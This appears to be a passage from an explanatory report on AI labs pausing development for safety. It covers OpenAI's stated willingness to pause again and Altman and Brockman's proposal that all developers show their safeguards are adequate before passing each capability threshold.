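The pauses show that a leading company can stop for two weeks, but not that an industry can stop for years. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that, after the first pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. By late September the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown, which President Trump has resisted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing development would have downsides but would be worth it, and OpenAI expects to have to "hit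 pause" again.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that all developers accept the same limits, so that a company that stops to fix its safeguards doesn't fall behind its competitors. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold would be or what evidence would be enough, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).
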